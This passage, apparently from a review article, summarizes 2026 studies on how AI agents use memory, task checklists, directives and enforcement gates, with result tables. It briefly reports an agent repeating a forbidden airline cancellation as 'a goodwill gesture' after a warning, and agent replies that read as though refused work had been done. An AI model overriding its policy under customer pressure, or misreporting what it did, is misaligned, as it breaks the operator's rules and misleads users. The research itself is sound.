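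The Act test is also strict. To pass, a reply had to reflect the preference better than a reply from the same model without memory, as judged by a language model. If the reply without memory already suggested bringing allergy medicine, a good reply with memory might not pass.

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, tested whether a model applies memories from long conversations between users and fictional characters. Given the relevant memories, the model answered 96.67% of direct questions about them but used them in its replies in only 50.65% of the situations where they mattered. For users' personal preferences, it did so in only 20%. In their own system, a small trained model first interprets what the user currently needs and chooses memories accordingly. With this system, use of memories rose to 59.03%, but accuracy on direct questions fell to 82.58%. The extra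 step seems to help the model connect a memory to the situation. But part of the gain may reflect the scoring, because the small model was trained with rewards for replies that a language model judged to be well grounded in the shared history, and another language model graded the test.

### Why the studies name different bottlenecks

Comparing ordinary memory systems with oracle conditions shows how much depends on the task.

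| Study | What the agent has to do | Ordinary memory | Right information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MEMTIER* | Answer questions about earlier sessions | 35% | 55% |
| Jia and colleagues | Answer direct questions | up to 73% | 97% |
| Jia and colleagues | Let shared history shape a reply | up to 35% | 51% |
| Li and colleagues | Let an unmentioned fact change the answer | up to 16% | 84% |

A direct question gives the agent words to search for and makes clear that the fact matters. Once the search succeeds, a capable model has little to do but read out the answer, which is why Yuan and colleagues found few cases where the agent retrieved a fact but failed to use it. When the agent has to apply a fact without being asked about it, it has neither kind of help, so retrieval and application both get harder.

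Whether delivery or application looks worse depends on how the researchers built the test. Li and colleagues chose facts that a search would miss, and their oracle condition showed the model only the fact and the request. Many of the facts concerned safety, which probably made them hard to overlook. Jia and colleagues supplied the right memories and asked for subtler adjustments, such as respecting a user's wish for distance, so application was the main obstacle left. Feng and colleagues analyzed only preferences that the system had just recalled, which excluded failures to store them in the first place. None of these figures measures what share of a deployed agent's failures comes from each stage.

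### What Anthropic has measured

Companies that sell memory tools mostly publish overall gains. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that context editing, which deletes old tool results as the context window fills up, improved performance by 29% on an internal test of agents that search for information. Adding a memory tool, with which the agent keeps notes in files, raised the improvement to 39%, so most of the benefit came from removing text. In a web search test with 100 turns, context editing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have overrun the window.

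The figures don't show whether the agents used the remaining information better or just had room to continue. Salle and colleagues' results suggest that the extra room may explain a good part of the improvement. Their agents already summarized their history when it grew too long, so they never ran out of space, and also deleting old tool results brought no measurable improvement.

Newer models seem to get more out of their own notes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's performance in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 may have written better notes, looked them up at better moments or followed them more consistently, but a game score doesn't show which of these contributed.

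## Is it enough to show an agent an accurate record?

In the memory studies, models sometimes failed to apply a fact even when researchers put it in the prompt. A task record should be easier to use than an old remark about hay fever, because it lists which steps are done and which have to wait. Zhang and colleagues, whose procurement agent booked the same insurance certificate twice, measured how much such a record helps when a program shows it to the agent, turns it into instructions or enforces it.

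### A project with changing steps

Each test is a simulated project of 44 turns. In one version, the brief lists ten steps, some with prerequisites. The user requests steps out of order, and midway through cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others. Each step is either ready, done, cancelled, or blocked by an unfinished prerequisite. The agent must carry out a requested step that is ready and decline one that is not. It may repeat a finished step only if the user explicitly orders a redo.

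The agent carries out a step by writing a one-line receipt with the step's completion code, which appears only in the brief, and the work-order number from the user's current message. The code identifies the step, and the number distinguishes a new booking from a mention of an old one. The program marks a step as done only when it has a valid receipt, not when a reply merely claims the work is finished.

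Every project includes two requests for blocked steps, two renewed requests for finished steps and a question about the cancelled step. A project counts as a success only if the agent makes no booking mistakes.

The researchers kept the model, brief and requests the same and varied what the agent received. In the transcript condition, it received only the brief and the conversation so far. In the checklist condition, a program added an accurate list of every step's status to each user message. In the directive condition, the program added one instruction about the current request, for example that the step was done and the agent should not redo it. In the enforcement gate condition, the program gave the same instruction and also refused any booking that the step's status ruled out.

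The checklist came from the software that generated the project. For the directives and the gate, the agent's own model first extracted the steps from the brief, and a separate call to the model, the matcher, identified which step each message was about. The record in these two conditions could therefore contain errors.

The table gives the percentage of 128 ten-step projects that succeeded. Lenient scoring does not count a booking line that the agent wrote while declining the request.

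| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Same, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38 | 50 | 80 | 25 |
| Checklist | 55 | 79 | 80 | 32 |
| Directive | 84 | 90 | 88 | 68 |
| Enforcement gate | 98 | 98 | 95 | 98 |

Since one mistake fails a whole project, small differences in accuracy per turn look larger in these figures. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the scored turns correctly with the transcript and 96% with the checklist.

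Which intervention helped most also depends on the scoring rule. Directives produced the largest improvement under strict scoring, but under lenient scoring the checklist raised success by 29 points and directives added 11 more. Displaying accurate state therefore accounted for most of the gain under lenient scoring, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable.

A version with real tools avoids this ambiguity, because the agent either calls a tool or doesn't. Across 50 projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded on 34% with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with the gate. The checklist reduced repeated steps from 39 to 2, but it helped much less with other mistakes. The agent still carried out 20 steps too early and 12 that the user had not requested.

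When the agent reasoned before each reply, the differences between conditions were smaller. On the ten-step projects, no condition was significantly better than the one before it. On 15-step projects with more prerequisites, the checklist still raised success from 63% to 88%. The gate (93%) did no better than directives (95%) on these projects.

Reasoning from the transcript helped much more when the brief stated that each step happens only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded on all 32 projects with that sentence and on 16 without it. The other 16 may not all have been failures, since without the sentence an agent could reasonably treat a new work order for a finished step as a request to repeat it.

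### Why the agent repeats a finished step

On the turn about the insurance certificate, the agent booked it again both when it worked from the transcript and when it had the checklist. With either the directive or the gate, it replied that the step was already complete under the original work order, so the gate had no repeat booking to refuse.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers took 248 such turns from Qwen3-235B's transcripts, changed one thing at a time and sampled eight replies to each version.

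| Change to the prompt | Replies that booked the step again |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top | 21% |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1% |
| Directive added to the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's own earlier booking rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's own earlier booking deleted | 79% |

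The agent clearly used its history, since deleting its earlier booking from that history made repeats almost four times as common. The form of the information mattered too, because the agent repeated the step more often when the booking was rewritten as prose, even though the rewrite kept the fact that the step was done.

In a separate run without random sampling, the agent booked 52 of the finished steps again. In 42 of those replies, it never mentioned that the step was done. It typically named the step, confirmed that its prerequisites were complete and booked it. The agent seems to check whether it can do a step but not whether it still needs to. A directive gives it the result of that missing check. The accurate table of locked files in Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment may not have been enough for the same reason.

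The smaller Qwen3.6-35B failed differently. In 58 of its 103 repeated bookings, it wrote that the step was done and that it would not book new work, then wrote the booking line anyway. When it used tools, it repeated a finished step only 2% of the time, so many of the errors in the text version were probably stray citations rather than decisions to redo the work.

### A ledger the agent writes itself

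In another condition, the agent kept its own ledger of finished and cancelled steps, which the program displayed every turn but never checked. With its own ledger, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded on 70% of the ten-step projects, compared with 55% with the accurate checklist. On the 15-step projects, the figures were 79% and 59%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a status commits the agent to it more strongly than reading one.

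The lenient scores make this less convincing. They are 81% for the ledger and 79% for the checklist on ten steps, and 80% and 77% on fifteen, so most of the ledger's advantage came from agents with the checklist writing booking lines inside refusals. Writing the status also didn't prevent every repeat. In 44 of the 46 cases where an agent with a ledger rebooked a finished step on the turn when it was asked about that step, its ledger already listed the step as done.

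Other evidence also suggests that an agent's own wording matters. Adding the five most similar past exchanges to the transcript, word for word, raised success on the ten-step projects from 38% to 67%. Adding facts that Mem0 had extracted from the same conversation raised it only to 43%, which could be chance. By contrast, Feng and colleagues found that Mem0's short statements worked better than a full history for user preferences. An agent often has to interpret a preference before applying it, whereas a receipt is already in the form the agent uses to recognize finished work.

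### What the gate's score measures

We can learn little about the model from the gate's 98% score, because an agent that ignored the record could have earned the same score. Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent with a simple policy that has no memory and tries to book whatever the user requests. With the gate, this policy succeeded on 99% of projects, and on all of them when the gate used a perfect record.

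The directive condition is more informative about the model because the agent can disobey. In 15-step projects without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of the directives not to carry out a step, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all 180. In the tool version, the gate never refused a call from Qwen3-235B, so that agent succeeded because of the directives alone.

The gate depends on an accurate record. When the researchers corrupted the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 6% with an average of 6.5. A single false "done" mark caused the project to fail in all 12 cases where it was the only error. Usually the agent obeyed a directive not to redo the step, which it had never done, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

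The matcher is another weak point. When a different model reworded the users' requests, the matcher still identified the right step 98% of the time, but success fell from 100% to 78% with the gate and from 92% to 58% with directives. Success did not fall significantly in the transcript and checklist conditions. Nearly all the matching errors involved one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher assigned to the wrong equipment order. The agent interpreted the phrase correctly when it read the transcript without directives.

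A refusal can also mislead the user. The gate reported each refusal to the agent only on the next turn, so 70 of 86 replies from Qwen3.6-35B read as though the refused work had been done. Reporting the refusal before the agent finished its reply eliminated this problem.

### Airline rules and a simulated week

The researchers also tested the gate on two benchmarks built by other groups. In the airline part of τ²-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer change or cancel bookings under a written policy, which was in the agent's prompt in every condition. The figures below come from 100 attempts per condition by Qwen3-235B.

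| Added to the agent | Attempts that passed | Actions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 26 |
| Booking status and applicable rules shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Enforcement gate | 54% | 0 |

Only the gate prevented every violation. Showing the agent the state produced nearly the same pass rate as the gate, and the three additions did not clearly differ. The display was more helpful than a plain record because a program had already worked out which rules forbade an action. The agent could still give in to pressure from a customer. After one warning, it repeated a forbidden cancellation as "a goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed a colleague had promised it.

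For Qwen3.6-35B, the gate made no clear difference (73.0% without it and 75.5% with it). Only 7 of this model's 200 attempts broke a rule that the gate could detect, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. Most of its mistakes were wrong details, such as the wrong flight, in changes that the policy allowed.

The conditions ranked differently on PM-Bench, where the agent works through a simulated week and must notice when each planned task is due. The signal may be an event in a short story, the time on a clock the agent has to check, or some other hidden status. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 with a displayed record of its plans and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates. The displayed record also worked better than a ledger that the agent wrote itself.

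A gate that allowed only tasks the matcher judged to be due lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score to 0.55, below the 0.63 the model achieved from the transcript alone. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, of which 17 were in fact due. A program can determine from the record whether a finished step may be repeated, but deciding whether an event in a story is the right signal takes judgment, and the program had to get that judgment from the same model it was supposed to correct.

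### Reciting a rule and breaking it

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, asked whether models that break a rule in a long conversation have forgotten it. A user sets one lasting rule, such as never recommending a product above $50, and then makes related requests. At a later turn, the researchers split the conversation into two copies. They continue one with an ordinary request to test whether the model follows the rule, and in the other they ask the model to list its current instructions. Because the copies are separate, the recall question can't remind the model of the rule during the behavior test.

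Seven models produced 875 replies, of which 79 failed. In 70 of those cases (89%), the model could state the rule when asked. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was similar for the other six models, at 27 of 32 (84%).

These figures overstate the problem, because a reply also counted as a failure if it obeyed the rule but handled the ordinary request badly. In a smaller check of 70 replies that scored rule-following and the ordinary request separately, 17 of the 30 failures had obeyed the rule. The other 13 had broken it, and the model could state the rule in just 3 of those cases. That count of 3 is probably too low, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to list its instructions in at least one case. GPT-5.4 graded the replies and was also one of the tested models, although two other graders agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample.

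A further test left out Gemini and used rules that a program could check. After 50 turns, the other six models recalled every numerical rule but broke the rule in 5 of 24 replies. In all five cases, the rule required the model to count something in its own reply, such as the words. The models may have tried to follow the rule and miscounted, in which case neither a better record nor a timely reminder would fix the error.

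Restating the rule fully corrected 49 of the original 79 failures. Zhu and Yuan do not report how many would have succeeded on a second try without the restatement.

They also tested what happens when the record is out of date. In one conversation, the user asked for every reply to end in "END" and later changed the word to "DONE". Models given only the conversation followed an old rule in 1 of 35 trials. When the prompt listed the old rule as still in force, they followed it in 26. They never did when the listing was up to date. Like the false "done" marks, this is evidence that models readily act on a record presented as a current instruction, even if the conversation contradicts it.

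### Choosing when to remind the agent

A program can also hold a fact back until the agent seems about to need it. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second agent does this. At every step, it reads the last eight messages, updates a store of requirements, facts and failed attempts, and then either writes a short reminder for the main agent or stays silent. In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records listed an ordinary member. The main agent paid compensation when it worked alone, but not when it was reminded to rely on the verified record.

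On 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 37.6% without reminders and 45.9% with them, a difference of seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 43.5% to 45.9%, a difference of two tasks. On the three parts of τ²-bench, Opus gained 2.5 points.

The second agent was always Opus 4.6, so Sonnet was getting help from a stronger model. The researchers varied that help on 278 τ²-bench tasks:

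| What Sonnet 4.5 receives | Tasks solved | Average of the three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Reminders when the second agent chooses | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| The whole store at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Advice from a second agent with no store | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Records retrieved by Mem0 | 60.8% | 62.1% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to combining a maintained store with selective reminders. The results give little evidence that the timing of reminders matters, because reminding the agent at every step worked about as well. Selecting what to show may matter more, since showing the whole store produced the smallest gain in tasks solved, though it was only about seven tasks behind selective reminders. Advice without any store produced nearly the full gain in tasks solved, which suggests that some of the benefit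 came from having a stronger model watch the agent. Each task was attempted only once, so most of these differences could be noise.

Poor reminders can make the main agent perform worse. When an untrained 27-billion-parameter model served as the second agent, the main agent's average score on a set of validation tasks fell slightly, from 0.709 to 0.693. Training the smaller model to manage the store and choose its reminders raised the score to 0.734.

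### Showing an agent the state of its own context

Most of these records restate what the agent could have worked out from the conversation. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, instead displayed information that is not in the text. Their system, VISTA, divides the context window into blocks and shows the agent each block's age and size in tokens, along with the space left in the window. The agent can archive blocks, leaving a short summary behind, and read the exact text back later. If the window overflows, the program disables ordinary tools until the agent makes room.

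An agent that can't see the size of each block in its context may archive the wrong ones. Suppose the context has 100 blocks and is 10,000 tokens over its limit. One block is an old tool result of 10,000 tokens that the agent no longer needs. The other 99 have 2,500 tokens each and will all be needed later. Archiving the large block alone would free enough room. An agent that archives blocks at random until it has enough room will archive an average of 3.9 blocks that it later has to retrieve.

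On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long tasks with large amounts of tool output, Gemini 3 Flash gave these results:

| Context management | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Agent archives and retrieves, without the display | 37.3% |
| Fixed rule archives, agent can retrieve | 44.0% |
| Agent has the display, but can't retrieve | 45.3% |
| Agent archives and retrieves, with the display | 50.7% |

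Without the display, the agent archived text 255 times and read it back only 57 times. With the display, it archived text 69 times, read it back 105 times, and solved ten more tasks. Letting the agent choose without the display was no better than the fixed rule and possibly worse.

Xu and colleagues also asked four models to estimate the size of their context. Without the display, the median error was between 43% and 84% of the true size. With the display, which put the answer in the prompt, the median error was zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still made mistakes when comparing the sizes of two blocks, though its accuracy rose from 67% without the display to 83% with it.
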